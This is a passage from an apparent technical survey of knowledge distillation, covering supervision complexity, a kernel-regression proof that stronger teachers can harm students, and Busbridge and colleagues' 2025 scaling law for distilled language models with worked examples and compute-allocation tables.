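A teacher can save far more data if the hard part of the task is finding a hidden structure. In a problem analysed in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025), the teacher needs at least on the order of d^(k−1) examples, where d is the number of input variables and k measures the difficulty of the task. For d = 100 and k = 6, that is on the order of ten billion examples. With the teacher's help, a narrower student needs a number that grows only as a fixed power of d, multiplied by a factor that depends on k. This saves data only for a developer who already has the teacher, because training the teacher still takes the larger number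 of examples.

### Targets too complex for the student

Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, measured how hard a set of targets is for a particular student. The difficulty depends on which inputs the student treats as similar, in the sense that a training step on one also changes its output for the other. A matrix K holds these similarities, and for a neural network it is known as the neural tangent kernel. If Y is the list of targets, the supervision complexity is

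Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y.

For example, two inputs might each have a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to the other. If both targets are +1, the complexity is 1.1. If one is +1 and the other −1, the complexity is 10, because the student has to separate inputs that it tends to treat alike. Softening the targets to +0.5 and −0.5 reduces the complexity to 2.5.

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that, apart from a small statistical term, the student's error rate is at most the sum of three quantities:

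- the teacher's error rate
- a penalty for examples on which the student disagrees with the teacher or agrees only narrowly
- a term that grows with the complexity of the teacher's predictions and shrinks with the number of examples

A better teacher has a lower error rate but may give more complex targets. Raising the temperature makes the targets simpler, but it also brings the student's outputs closer to zero, which narrows the margin by which the student agrees with the teacher. So neither the most accurate teacher nor the softest targets always give the best bound.

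They measured the complexity for LeNet, a simple image classifier, at different stages of its training. Early in training, a fully trained teacher's predictions were about as complex for LeNet as random labels. They then saved the teacher at intervals during its own training and had the student learn from each version in turn, so that it got easier targets first. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a temperature of 4, averaged over three runs.

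| Student | Teacher | No teacher | Finished teacher | Successive versions | Teacher's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | ResNet-56 | 47.3 | 59.9 | 66.1 | 72.0 |
| LeNet | ResNet-110 | 47.2 | 59.0 | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| ResNet-20 | ResNet-56 | 67.7 | 71.6 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-20 | ResNet-110 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 73.4 |

Following the teacher's progress added more than six points for LeNet and almost nothing for ResNet-20, which is much closer to its teachers in ability. This is consistent with the idea that complex targets mainly hurt weak students. It also fits the earlier finding that stopping a teacher's training early can produce a better student.

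When Harutyunyan and colleagues merged the 100 categories into two, LeNet's accuracy still rose from 71.5 percent without a teacher to 73.6 percent with a fully trained ResNet-56 and 76.1 percent with successive versions saved during its training. With two categories, each image has only one wrong answer, so the teacher's probabilities contain no information about which wrong answers resemble the right one. That information, which Hinton and colleagues emphasised, therefore cannot be the only reason distillation works.

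The proof applies to kernel methods, and to neural networks only to the extent that they behave like their linear approximations. With more than two classes, the complexity term also includes a factor of four times the number of classes. For a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens this factor is about 129,000, so the bound is unlikely to give a useful number for a language model. The practical remedy is also unproven for language models. Peng and colleagues trained one student on probabilities from the start of its teacher's training, so it also followed an improving teacher, and it did much worse than with no teacher. But this was not a full test of the method, because the student never learned from the finished teacher.

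### A proof that a larger teacher can hurt

The bounds of Menon and colleagues and of Harutyunyan and colleagues limit how bad a student can be, but neither shows that improving the teacher can make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues prove that it can in a simplified form of kernel regression. Each model approximates a target by adding up basis functions from a fixed list, each multiplied by a coefficient, and a larger model can use more of the list. The functions are independent of one another, so a model's error is the square root of the sum of its squared errors on the coefficients. Data are unlimited, but each model has a norm limit, which caps the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients.

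Suppose the target has four coefficients of 2, so its norm is 4. The student can use only the first two functions, and both models have a norm limit of 3. The teacher gets as close to the target as it can, and the student then gets as close to the teacher as it can.

| Functions the teacher can use | Teacher's coefficients | Teacher's error | Student's coefficients | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
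| 1 | 2 | 3.46 | 2, 0 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 2.83 | 2, 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.73, 1.73, 1.73 | 2.05 | 1.73, 1.73 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.92 |

With two functions, the teacher can use the true coefficients because their norm, 2.83, is below the limit of 3. With three, the norm would be 3.46, so the teacher has to multiply every coefficient by 3/3.46, or 0.87. This introduces small errors on the first two functions but greatly reduces the error on the third, so the teacher's total error falls. The student copies the errors on the first two functions but cannot use the third. Adding a fourth function has the same effect.

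The teacher hurts the student when it fits parts of the target that the student cannot learn, because its norm limit then forces it to shrink the parts that the student can learn. If the limit were 4 or more, the teacher could keep all four coefficients at 2, and the student's error would stay at 2.83. A student trained directly on the target would also have an error of 2.83, so in this example the best teacher only matches supervised training and the larger ones do worse.

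The student's norm limit can delay the harm. Let S be the norm of the true coefficients on the functions the student can use, and D the student's limit. Once the teacher has at least as many functions as the student, the student multiplies the true coefficients by the smaller of the teacher's factor and D/S. Giving the teacher more functions lowers its factor but leaves D/S unchanged. The student's error is therefore flat while D/S is smaller, and rises once the teacher's factor is smaller. The wording of the published proof appears to swap these two conditions, but the lemmas it relies on give this order. In the example, reducing the student's limit to 2.3 makes its error 2.88 with a two-function or three-function teacher and 2.92 with a four-function one.

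Other theory also supports the conclusion that a teacher's size alone does no harm. In the linear regression of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the teacher has every feature the student has, so it can represent anything the student can, and the student loses nothing by learning from it. Xie and colleagues also study a teacher that is larger than its student and does not hurt it. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) derives the student's limit for a simple classifier, which can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge it can represent.

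In the proof, the norm limit represents the finite capacity of a real network, and the stronger teacher must be worse than a weaker one at exactly the things the student could learn. It is less clear that language models make this trade-off, because a large model that predicts difficult text better than a small one usually predicts easy text at least as well. The harm in the example is also small. When the teacher goes from two functions to four, its error falls by almost two thirds, while the student's rises by about 3 percent.

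### A test on small neural networks

Busbridge and colleagues expected the principle to extend beyond kernel regression and tested small neural networks on an artificial task with easy and hard cases. Each input is a row of digits, all 0, 1 or 2, with one position marked. If the marked digit is 0, the case is easy because the answer is the marked position. Otherwise, the case is hard because the network has to search for another position with the same digit. For example, if the sixth position is marked in the row 1 1 2 0 1 2 0 0, the marked digit is 2 and the answer is the third position, where the other 2 is.

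All the networks had two hidden layers and differed only in the width of those layers. For a student of width 256, widening the teacher improved both loss and accuracy up to a point, then worsened them. Much smaller students could not learn the task from any teacher, and large enough ones matched their teachers, so a wider teacher hurt only students between these extremes. When the teacher's width was fixed at 512, training it on more data also helped the student at first and then hurt it. Since the teacher's size did not change, the harm must have come from how completely it had learned the task.

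This experiment shows that the effect occurs in neural networks without an explicit norm limit, but it does not identify the cause. A teacher that has mastered the task also gets the easy cases right, so it need not have lost accuracy on anything the student could learn. The teacher's targets for the hard cases may instead be too complex for the student, as Harutyunyan and colleagues would predict, and take up capacity that it needs for the easy ones. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a bound that allows for several causes at once, adding terms for the teacher's bias and variance, the student's limited capacity and a mismatch in how the two models represent their inputs.

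Busbridge and colleagues did find that the divergence between teacher and student in their language models grew as the teacher improved, which is one sign of difficult targets. All these accounts concern students that learn from a teacher's probabilities or numerical predictions. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cautions that such analyses do not straightforwardly apply when the student learns from reasoning the teacher has written out, where each target is a single token.

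## February 2025: a formula for the loss of a distilled language model

By the end of 2024, several teams had seen a stronger teacher produce a worse student, but had only rough and conflicting rules for predicting when this would happen. In February 2025, Busbridge and colleagues, five researchers at Apple and one from Oxford, published a formula that predicts a student's loss on held-out text using only the student's size, the number of distillation tokens and the teacher's loss. They presented the final version that July at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

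### The models and the text

Every model in the study was a transformer of the same basic design, with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. A teacher could be larger or smaller than its student. All the text came from the English part of C4, a collection of cleaned-up web pages. Teachers and students trained on separate portions of it, so that reusing the teacher's training text would not affect the results. The longest runs used 512 billion tokens.

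The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities (λ = 1), at a temperature of 1. Including real text in the objective would have made the results harder to interpret, because a student with a poor teacher could have learned from the text instead.

The earlier experiments by Peng and colleagues left a doubt about training recipes, because changing the recipe sometimes mattered more than changing the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues reduced this problem with µP, a method that scales a model's settings so that a learning rate tuned on a small model also suits a large one. When they tested it for distillation, the same learning rate, 0.01, was best for students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters with teachers of 546 million to 7.75 billion. Changing it tenfold altered the student's loss by less than 0.1 nats. A badly chosen learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain why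 one teacher produced a better student than another.

### Three sets of experiments

The student's loss could depend on its parameter count (N_S), the number of tokens it is distilled on (D_S), the teacher's parameter count (N_T) and the number of tokens the teacher was trained on (D_T). If every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data would always rise together, and a fit could not separate their effects. Busbridge and colleagues therefore ran three sets of experiments.

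In one set of experiments, the researchers distilled each of six teachers into students of many sizes. The teachers had up to 7.75 billion parameters, and each had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The students had compute budgets of 3 × 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOPs, with a few at 3 × 10²¹. These budgets covered the student's training but not the compute used to run the teacher. Within a budget, a larger student gets fewer tokens. For example, 10²⁰ FLOPs can train a 546-million-parameter student on about 30 billion tokens, or a 1.82-billion-parameter one on about 9 billion. Comparing such students shows how much size and data each contribute to a student's quality when the teacher stays the same.

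Another set of runs held the students fixed and varied the teachers. The four students had between 198 million and 1.82 billion parameters, and each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The teachers were trained at four compute budgets, and within each budget, larger teachers trained on less data. These runs show how the teacher affects the student, and whether the teacher's size and training data have separate effects.

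The remaining set, which covered the widest range, paired ten teachers, all trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, with students of five sizes trained at several token-to-parameter ratios, up to 320. Fitting the formula did not strictly require these runs, but they showed the capacity gap directly. As the teacher improved, the student's loss fell at first and eventually rose.

### Teacher size and teacher data matter only through teacher loss

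The experiments with varied teachers suggested that only the teacher's loss matters to the student's quality. The supervised law predicts a loss of 2.21 both for a teacher with 1 billion parameters trained on 167 billion tokens and for one with 9.2 billion parameters trained on 18 billion tokens. Each takes about 10²¹ FLOPs to train. If so, these two teachers should produce equally good students.

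Busbridge and colleagues plotted the student's loss against the teacher's loss and found that the results for each student size fell along one smooth curve, whatever combination of size and data had produced the teacher. They could therefore replace two of the four possible inputs, the teacher's size (N_T) and amount of training data (D_T), with one, the teacher's loss (L_T).

This helps explain some earlier results. Llama 3.1 8B produced a better student than Llama 2 7B, a teacher of similar size, and Cho and Hariharan improved a student by stopping its teacher's training early, which raises the teacher's loss without changing its size. Even a fairly small teacher can be too strong for a student if the teacher has trained for long enough.

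The same experiments showed that larger students need better teachers. The 198-million-parameter student did better with every teacher in this set than it would have with supervised training on the same number of tokens. The 1.82-billion-parameter student did so only with teachers from the largest compute budget, 10²¹ FLOPs.

But the evidence covers a limited range. In Busbridge and colleagues' plot of the finding, teacher losses run from roughly 2.2 to 2.6, and all the teachers have the same design and were trained on text from the same source. Song and Zheng therefore describe teacher loss as a sufficient summary only within the family of models studied. Two teachers with the same average loss could differ in what they predict well, and this seems more likely if they were trained on different text.

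*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives teacher size a separate role in a law for another kind of distillation. The law describes teachers by their size and test scores, and predicts that when two teachers have the same score, the larger one produces the worse student. This doesn't refute the 2025 finding, because the training method and the measure of quality are both different, but it is a reason not to assume that one number can adequately describe a teacher in every setting.

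### Building the formula

Busbridge and colleagues did not derive their law from first principles. They chose a formula with three properties that they thought it should have, and then fitted it to the data:

- A student with unlimited parameters and data should end up with the same loss as its teacher.
- A teacher that has learned nothing should produce a student that has learned nothing, however large the student is.
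- Beyond some point, improving the teacher should make the student worse.

The formula is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (L̃_S d₁))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

where L_S is the student's loss and L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by supervised training on the same number of tokens, according to the supervised law. The other nine symbols are fitted constants:

| Constant | Value | Constant | Value | Constant | Value |
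|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 2243 | β′ | 0.637 | c₁ | 522.6 |
| B′ | 24181 | γ′ | 0.764 | d₁ | 1.315 |
| α′ | 0.321 | c₀ | 2.549 | f₁ | 0.090 |

The first term, L_T, is the loss the student would have if it copied the teacher perfectly. The second term, a product of three factors, is the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's.

The last factor has the same form as the supervised law without E. It shrinks as the student gets more parameters or tokens, and it reaches zero when both are unlimited. The student's loss then equals the teacher's, which is the first property.

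The factor L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The factor is close to zero for a very bad teacher. A teacher that gave all 32,168 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,168, or 10.4. The formula predicts that its student would also have a loss of 10.4, whatever the student's size, which satisfies the second property.

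The middle factor depends on how the teacher's loss compares with L̃_S, the loss the student could reach on its own. With the fitted constants it has the following values:

| Teacher's loss divided by L̃_S | Middle factor |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 1.10 | 0.002 |

This factor is close to 1 when the teacher is much better than the student could be on its own. If the teacher is worse, the factor is almost zero and the student ends up with the teacher's loss.

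Mathematicians call this a broken power law because it joins two power laws. The gap is proportional to L_T raised to the power −c₀ when the teacher is strong, and to the far steeper power −(c₀ + c₁) when it is very weak. The constant d₁ sets the ratio of L_T to L̃_S where the power changes, and f₁ sets how gradual the change is. Most of the drop happens when the two losses are nearly equal, because c₁ is so large that the factor has almost vanished by the time the ratio reaches the fitted d₁ of 1.315, where the teacher's loss is about 30 percent above L̃_S.

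The individual values of c₁, d₁ and f₁ are therefore less meaningful than their combined effect. Busbridge and colleagues estimated each constant's uncertainty by refitting the law to 4,096 random resamples of the data. The interval for c₁ runs from 522.6 to 522.6. This zero width probably means that the data barely constrain c₁ on its own, because changes in d₁ and f₁ can make up for changes in c₁.

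### A worked example

For example, the supervised law gives L̃_S = 2.515 for a student with 546 million parameters, distilled on 10.9 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It gives L_T = 2.251 for the teacher, which has 1.82 billion parameters and was also trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

In the last factor, the size term A′/N_S^α′ is 3.52 and the data term B′/D_S^β′ is 0.01. Raising their sum to the power 0.764 gives 2.62. The factor L_T^(−c₀) is 0.126 and the middle factor is 0.522. The gap is the product,

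0.126 × 0.522 × 2.62 = 0.17,

and the student's predicted loss is 2.25 + 0.17 = 2.42.

Busbridge and colleagues measured this loss for such a pair using forward KL divergence, as they did throughout the main study. The two values agree to two decimal places, assuming that both models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as in the related tests.

The data term is so small that extra tokens have almost no direct effect. They help mainly by lowering L̃_S, which reduces the middle factor. Distilling the same student on 175 billion tokens, or 320 per parameter, lowers L̃_S from 2.515 to 2.295. The next table gives the student's predicted loss for both amounts of data and several teachers. All the teachers except the last have 20 training tokens per parameter. The last is hypothetical, and its loss is lower than the law predicts for any of the others.

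| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss after 10.9 billion tokens | Student's loss after 175 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | – | 2.515 | 2.295 |
| 546 million | 2.515 | 2.543 | 2.516 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.251 | 2.424 | 2.307 |
| 4.82 billion | 2.077 | 2.388 | 2.272 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.004 | 2.376 | 2.275 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.935 | 2.366 | 2.282 |
| Imaginary | 1.600 | 2.379 | 2.358 |

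With 10.9 billion tokens, each better real teacher produces a better student, and the student starts to get worse only when the teacher's loss is below about 1.78. With 175 billion tokens, the 4.82-billion-parameter teacher produces the best student in the table, and the two stronger teachers produce slightly worse ones.

A teacher also has to be somewhat better than the student could be on its own. The 546-million-parameter teacher is the same size as the student, and supervised training on 10.9 billion tokens would give the student the same training as the teacher. At that token count, the formula predicts a slightly higher loss for distillation from this teacher than for supervised training. At 175 billion tokens, even distillation from the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher no longer beats supervised training.

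### Where the turning point comes from

In the formula, improving the teacher lowers its loss, L_T, but widens the gap between student and teacher. The student improves as long as L_T falls by more than the gap grows.

The last column of the table shows how the balance changes as the teacher grows. Replacing the 1.82-billion-parameter teacher with the 4.82-billion-parameter one lowers the teacher's loss by 0.174 and widens the gap by 0.138, so the student's loss falls by about 0.035. Moving from there to the 12.6-billion-parameter teacher lowers the teacher's loss by another 0.142 but widens the gap by 0.153, so the student's loss rises by about 0.011.

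The best teacher is the one for which the two effects cancel. For the student trained on 175 billion tokens, that teacher has a loss of about 2.08 nats. Reducing this loss by 1 percent, or 0.021 nats, widens the gap of 0.194 nats by 10.7 percent, which is also 0.021 nats, so the student's loss stays the same.

The gap widens this quickly because the middle factor is still rising steeply when the teacher is only a little better than L̃_S. Once the teacher is far ahead, a 1 percent reduction in its loss widens the gap by only about 2.5 percent, but the gap is already large by then, so the harm continues. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the capacity gap is a difference in learning ability, and that a difference in size is only a special case. Learning ability includes how much a model can represent and how well training can find a good solution.

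The formula describes the turning point but doesn't explain why real models have one. Busbridge and colleagues' proof for kernel regression gives one possible cause. Menon and colleagues had linked the capacity gap in image classifiers to another, overconfident teachers. Busbridge and colleagues compared the confidence of seven of their language-model teachers with how often each teacher's top prediction was right, and the average difference was only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. They argue that the difference was small because the teachers were trained on far more tokens than they had parameters, with almost no repeated text. Since the capacity gap appeared anyway, overconfident teachers cannot be its only cause.

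They also looked at where a 198-million-parameter student failed to match its teachers. The largest teachers were often confident about the next token where the student was unsure. Those teachers may have learned to recognise patterns that the student could not, though the measurement does not show which patterns.

### How well the formula fits

Busbridge and colleagues fitted the formula to 697 distilled students. They started the fitting procedure from many initial values and used an error measure that limits the influence of unusual runs. The formula matched the students' losses to within about 1 percent.

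To test whether the law could predict the losses of better students than those it was fitted to, the researchers refitted it using only students with losses above 2.3, then predicted the rest, whose losses went down to about 2.0. The error again stayed within about 1 percent. A developer would use the law in a similar way, fitting it to small training runs to plan a large one, but a loss of 2.0 on C4 is still far from the range of the largest commercial models.

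An error of one percent is also large compared with some of the effects the law describes. For a student with a loss of 2.3, it is 0.023 nats, about twice the increase in loss caused by the 12.6-billion-parameter teacher in the worked example. The errors for two similar teachers may partly cancel, so the law may rank them correctly even when neither prediction is exact. Still, the law is more reliable for ruling out a very unsuitable teacher than for choosing between two good ones.

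The formula also behaves plausibly far outside the data. A student's parameters limit what it can represent however it is trained, so with unlimited data, distillation should not reach a lower loss than supervised training. The fitted formula is roughly consistent with this. For the 546-million-parameter student, it gives a lowest possible loss of 2.187 with the best teacher and 2.180 with supervised training. Busbridge and colleagues found similar agreement for students from 100 million to 100 billion parameters. The form of the equation does not guarantee this agreement, since other values of the constants would break it.

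### The older rule about teacher size

Zhang and colleagues had found that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the student's size, whatever that size is. Busbridge and colleagues describe such a linear rule as a special case of their own result. In their law, the best teacher loss for a given number of distillation tokens falls as a power law in the student's size. If all the available teachers are compute-optimal, each loss corresponds to one teacher size, so the law also gives the best teacher size for each student.

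The fitted constants support the older rule that the best teacher's size is a roughly fixed multiple of the student's, but they give a different multiple. With 250 billion distillation tokens, the best teacher for a 1-billion-parameter student has a loss of 1.99, which a compute-optimal model reaches with about 8.5 billion parameters. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the best teacher has a loss of 1.84, which takes about 26 billion parameters, more than any model in the study had. In both cases the best teacher is nearly nine times the student's size.

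With few distillation tokens, the best teacher is a much larger multiple of the student's size. The 546-million-parameter student distilled on 10.9 billion tokens would do best with a compute-optimal teacher of about 47 billion parameters, almost 90 times its size. That figure is a long extrapolation, and the predicted loss is only 0.012 nats lower than with a 12.6-billion-parameter teacher, so it mainly shows that the student's loss changes little with teacher size near the minimum.

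The difference from 2.5 probably arises because Zhang and colleagues pruned their students from the teachers, while Busbridge and colleagues trained all of theirs from scratch. A developer who prunes a student from its teacher may therefore still need a teacher closer to the student's size than the 2025 law suggests.

### Students that beat their teachers

Some students reached a lower loss than their teachers. In the experiments with fixed teachers, this happened with teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters when the student was larger than the teacher and had enough compute.

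Busbridge and colleagues examined one such pair more closely, a teacher with 546 million parameters and a student with 1.82 billion, and varied the distillation data from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. The student did better than its teacher with a moderate amount of data, but with more data its loss rose again and approached the teacher's, even though the quality of supervision for each token stayed the same.

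They suggest that the larger student can represent everything the teacher does, including its mistakes, and learns to reproduce it all given enough of the teacher's predictions. This explains why the student returns to the teacher's loss but, as they acknowledge, not how it first reached a lower one. Someone distilling from a weaker teacher would need to stop training before the student copies the teacher too closely, or also train the student on real text.

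The formula cannot reproduce this result. All three factors in the gap are positive, so the predicted L_S is always higher than L_T. For the 1.82-billion-parameter student and its 546-million-parameter teacher, with 20 distillation tokens per parameter, the formula predicts a loss of 2.515 for both, to three decimal places. The fit can still be accurate to within 1 percent if students beat their teachers only slightly, but it cannot predict when they will do so or by how much.

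### Limits of the evidence

All the text in the study comes from C4, and Busbridge and colleagues warn that the fitted constants may not hold for other datasets or model designs. The longest runs had to repeat some of the text. Earlier work had found that repeating C4 up to four times does little harm in supervised training, but Busbridge and colleagues did not establish whether the same is true of distillation.

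The teacher and the student always learned from the same kind of text, so the law does not cover the common case where a developer downloads a teacher trained on unknown data and distils it on different text. Busbridge and colleagues suspect that the student would then learn the word patterns of the teacher's original data instead of those in the new text. If the new text is unlike anything in the teacher's training data, the teacher might provide little useful information. In either case, the teacher's loss on its original data would be a poor guide to the student's loss on the new text.

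The law predicts loss, but most users care about what a model can do. On nine English tests of common sense, reading and factual knowledge, the students' scores closely followed their losses, and distilled and supervised models with the same loss scored about the same. But most of the models scored near chance on MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to training only on C4. Their results therefore provide very little evidence about how well distillation passes on reasoning.

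The students also always learned from the teacher's full probabilities, and Busbridge and colleagues call for a separate study of text distillation. For instance, a student that sees only the teacher's top choice at each position becomes overconfident, unlike the students in the main experiments.

Nobody appears to have repeated the fit on other data or with another family of models. Later pretraining work does not directly test the law. For example, the distillation runs in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) combine the teacher's probabilities with real text, while the 2025 law assumes that the student learns from the teacher alone.

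## What the 2025 formula says about dividing compute between teacher and student

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to decide whether to use a teacher and, if so, how much of the budget to spend on it. Busbridge and colleagues combined their formula for the student's loss with an estimate of the compute distillation requires, then searched numerically for the choices that give the lowest loss. Their answers are therefore mostly predictions of the fitted formula, not direct measurements.

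### What a distilled student costs

The cost has up to three parts:

total FLOPs ≈ 6 N_S D_S + p × 2 N_T D_S + q × 6 N_T D_T

The first part is the compute used to train a student with N_S parameters on D_S tokens. The second is teacher inference, running the teacher on those same tokens to get its probabilities. This needs no backward pass, so it takes 2 FLOPs per parameter instead of 6. The third is the compute used to train a teacher with N_T parameters on D_T tokens. The switches p and q are 1 if the developer has to spend compute on that part and 0 if not.

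The two switches give four ways of accounting:

| Teacher inference | Teacher training | When this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | The developer already has the teacher's outputs, or spreads their cost over very many students |
| Paid | Free | The teacher exists, but the developer has to run it on the student's text |
| Free | Paid | The developer trains a teacher and stores its outputs for many students |
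| Paid | Paid | The developer trains a teacher for a single student |

The top row is the best case for distillation and the bottom row is the worst. The third row is less favorable to distillation than it looks, because it counts all of the teacher's training compute in one student's budget even though many students will share the teacher's outputs. A value of q between 0 and 1 could represent one student's share of that compute, such as 0.1 for one of ten students, but Busbridge and colleagues worked out only the four extreme cases.

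### A 1-billion-parameter student with two teachers

Supervised training of a 1-billion-parameter student takes 6 billion FLOPs per token. Running an existing 7-billion-parameter teacher adds 14 billion, so the same compute budget covers only 30 percent as many tokens. The teacher uses 70 percent of the compute even though it is not being trained. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses the same estimate and similarly concludes that the teacher's size and the amount of data determine most of the compute, while training the student accounts for a relatively small part.

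With a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the total is 146 billion FLOPs per token, and the budget buys 4 percent as many tokens.

Distillation from the smaller teacher is therefore worthwhile only if the student learns more than three times as much from each token as it would in supervised training. The next table applies the fitted laws to this case. The teacher was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which gives it a loss of 2.02.

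| Budget (FLOPs) | Supervised training | Distillation, free teacher | Distillation, paying for teacher inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.375 (20 billion tokens) | 2.280 (20 billion) | 2.334 (6 billion) |
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 2.289 (50 billion) | 2.235 (50 billion) | 2.293 (15 billion) |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.240 (100 billion) | 2.205 (100 billion) | 2.260 (30 billion) |

At the smallest budget, distillation produces a better student than supervised training, even when the budget includes the compute for running the teacher. The two methods perform equally well at about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and supervised training is better above that. If the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation remains better until the student has seen about 1.8 trillion tokens, which takes 40 times as much compute. Whether the budget includes teacher inference can therefore matter more than any other choice.

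The formula is unreliable for the 70-billion-parameter teacher. No teacher in the study had more than 12.6 billion parameters, and the student would see only 0.8 billion tokens at the smallest budget in the table and 4.1 billion at the largest. The formula predicts nearly the same loss for both budgets, 2.29 and 2.28, but it is hard to believe that a 1-billion-parameter student could learn almost everything it can from its teacher in less than one token per parameter.

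### Why supervised training catches up

The student's size sets the same lower limit on its loss under distillation and supervised training, so supervised training matches distillation once it has enough data. A teacher can only help the student approach that limit sooner.

A badly chosen teacher can also limit how low the student's loss can go. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the supervised law gives a lowest possible loss of 2.08 with unlimited data. With unlimited distillation data, the formula gives 2.10 for the 7-billion-parameter teacher above and 2.25 for a teacher whose own loss is 2.25. A student gets close to the supervised limit only with the best teacher for that student.

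Distillation keeps its advantage for longer when the student is larger. A large model continues to benefit from extra text after a small one has almost stopped improving, so there is more time for the teacher to speed up its progress. With the best possible teacher, free of charge, the published constants put the point where supervised training catches up at these levels:

| Student's parameters | Tokens | Student's training compute (FLOPs) |
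|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3 trillion | 2 × 10²² |
| 3 billion | 4.5 trillion | 8 × 10²² |
| 10 billion | 27 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

These figures are rough, because the two methods' losses are nearly equal long before they cross. After 1 trillion tokens, the best teacher lowers the 1-billion-parameter student's loss by only 0.005 nats, about a quarter of the formula's typical error. The order of magnitude and the upward trend are more reliable than the exact numbers. The longest runs in the study used 512 billion tokens, so all three crossings are also extrapolations.

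Small models are now often trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, and in that range the formula predicts little or no advantage from a teacher. For a 1-billion-parameter model, training without a teacher catches up with distillation at about 3,000 tokens per parameter, even when the teacher's compute is not counted.

As a compromise, Busbridge and colleagues suggest distilling first, then switching to supervised training once the student is near its limit. They did not test this schedule, but it resembles the ones that worked best for Cho and Hariharan and for Peng and colleagues.

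### Training a teacher for one student

If the developer has to train the teacher and will use it for only one student, the formula predicts a lower loss from supervised training than from distillation at every student size. At very large budgets the two methods give nearly the same loss, because the teacher's training becomes a small part of the total and both students approach the same limit.

In the example, training the 7-billion-parameter teacher takes 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The largest budget in the table is enough to distil the student on 30 billion tokens. Adding it to the teacher's compute brings the total to 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the student's loss is 2.26. With the same total compute, supervised training could use 1.08 trillion tokens and reach a loss of 2.14. A smaller teacher narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Training a 5-billion-parameter teacher on 100 billion tokens leaves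 enough compute to distil the student on about 220 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.18.

Busbridge and colleagues think this result was to be expected, because otherwise training a teacher first and then distilling it would beat training the student directly on the text with the same total compute. Their argument is a reason to doubt the opposite result but doesn't rule it out, since two-stage methods can save compute in other settings and the study did not train matched pairs of models with the teacher's training included in the budget. In their original abstract, they wrote that supervised learning "should be done instead" in this case, but they softened this to "generally preferable" in the published version.

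### The best teacher under each way of accounting

The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a developer who spends no compute on training or running the teacher can use any combination of the two that reaches the right loss. Otherwise, the combination that takes the least compute depends on whether the developer has to train the teacher, run it, or both.

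If the compute budget includes training the teacher but not running it, the best teacher is compute-optimal in the usual supervised sense: it has the lowest loss for its training compute, since its size doesn't affect later compute use. If the budget includes running the teacher but not training it, a small, overtrained teacher is best because it uses less compute per token. In Busbridge and colleagues' search, the optimum for this second case was always the most teacher training data they allowed, an unrealistic 10¹⁷ tokens, or about 50,000 times the size of C4.

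A more realistic case shows the same effect. According to the fitted law, a 3-billion-parameter teacher trained on about 600 billion tokens has the same loss as the 7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 140 billion. Running the smaller teacher takes 6 billion FLOPs per token instead of 14 billion, so 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is enough to distill the 1-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens instead of 30 billion. The student's predicted loss falls from 2.260 to 2.235, slightly better than the 2.240 of supervised training. The smaller teacher takes 5 × 10²¹ more FLOPs to train, but the developer saves that much compute after distilling students on about 620 billion tokens in all.

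When the compute budget must cover the teacher's training and inference as well as the student's training, the best teacher depends on the size of that budget. At small budgets the student sees few tokens, so teacher inference takes little compute and the best teacher is roughly compute-optimal. As the budget grows, the student's training tokens increase faster than the teacher's, and a larger teacher adds more to the inference compute. The best teacher grows until it is somewhat larger than the student, then stays at about that size while its training data increase, and shrinks at very high budgets.

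Busbridge and colleagues summarise how to divide the budget in this case as follows:

| Student's parameters | Total compute (FLOPs) | Best use of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion | Up to about 10²¹ | Mostly training the teacher |
| Up to about 3 billion | 10²⁵ or more | Half on training the student and half on teacher inference, with much less on training the teacher |
| 10 billion or more | Up to about 10²¹ | Mostly training the student |
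| 10 billion or more | 10²⁵ or more | Equal parts on training the student, teacher inference and training the teacher |

Training the student takes 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token and running the teacher takes 2, so the two use equal compute when the teacher has three times as many parameters as the student.

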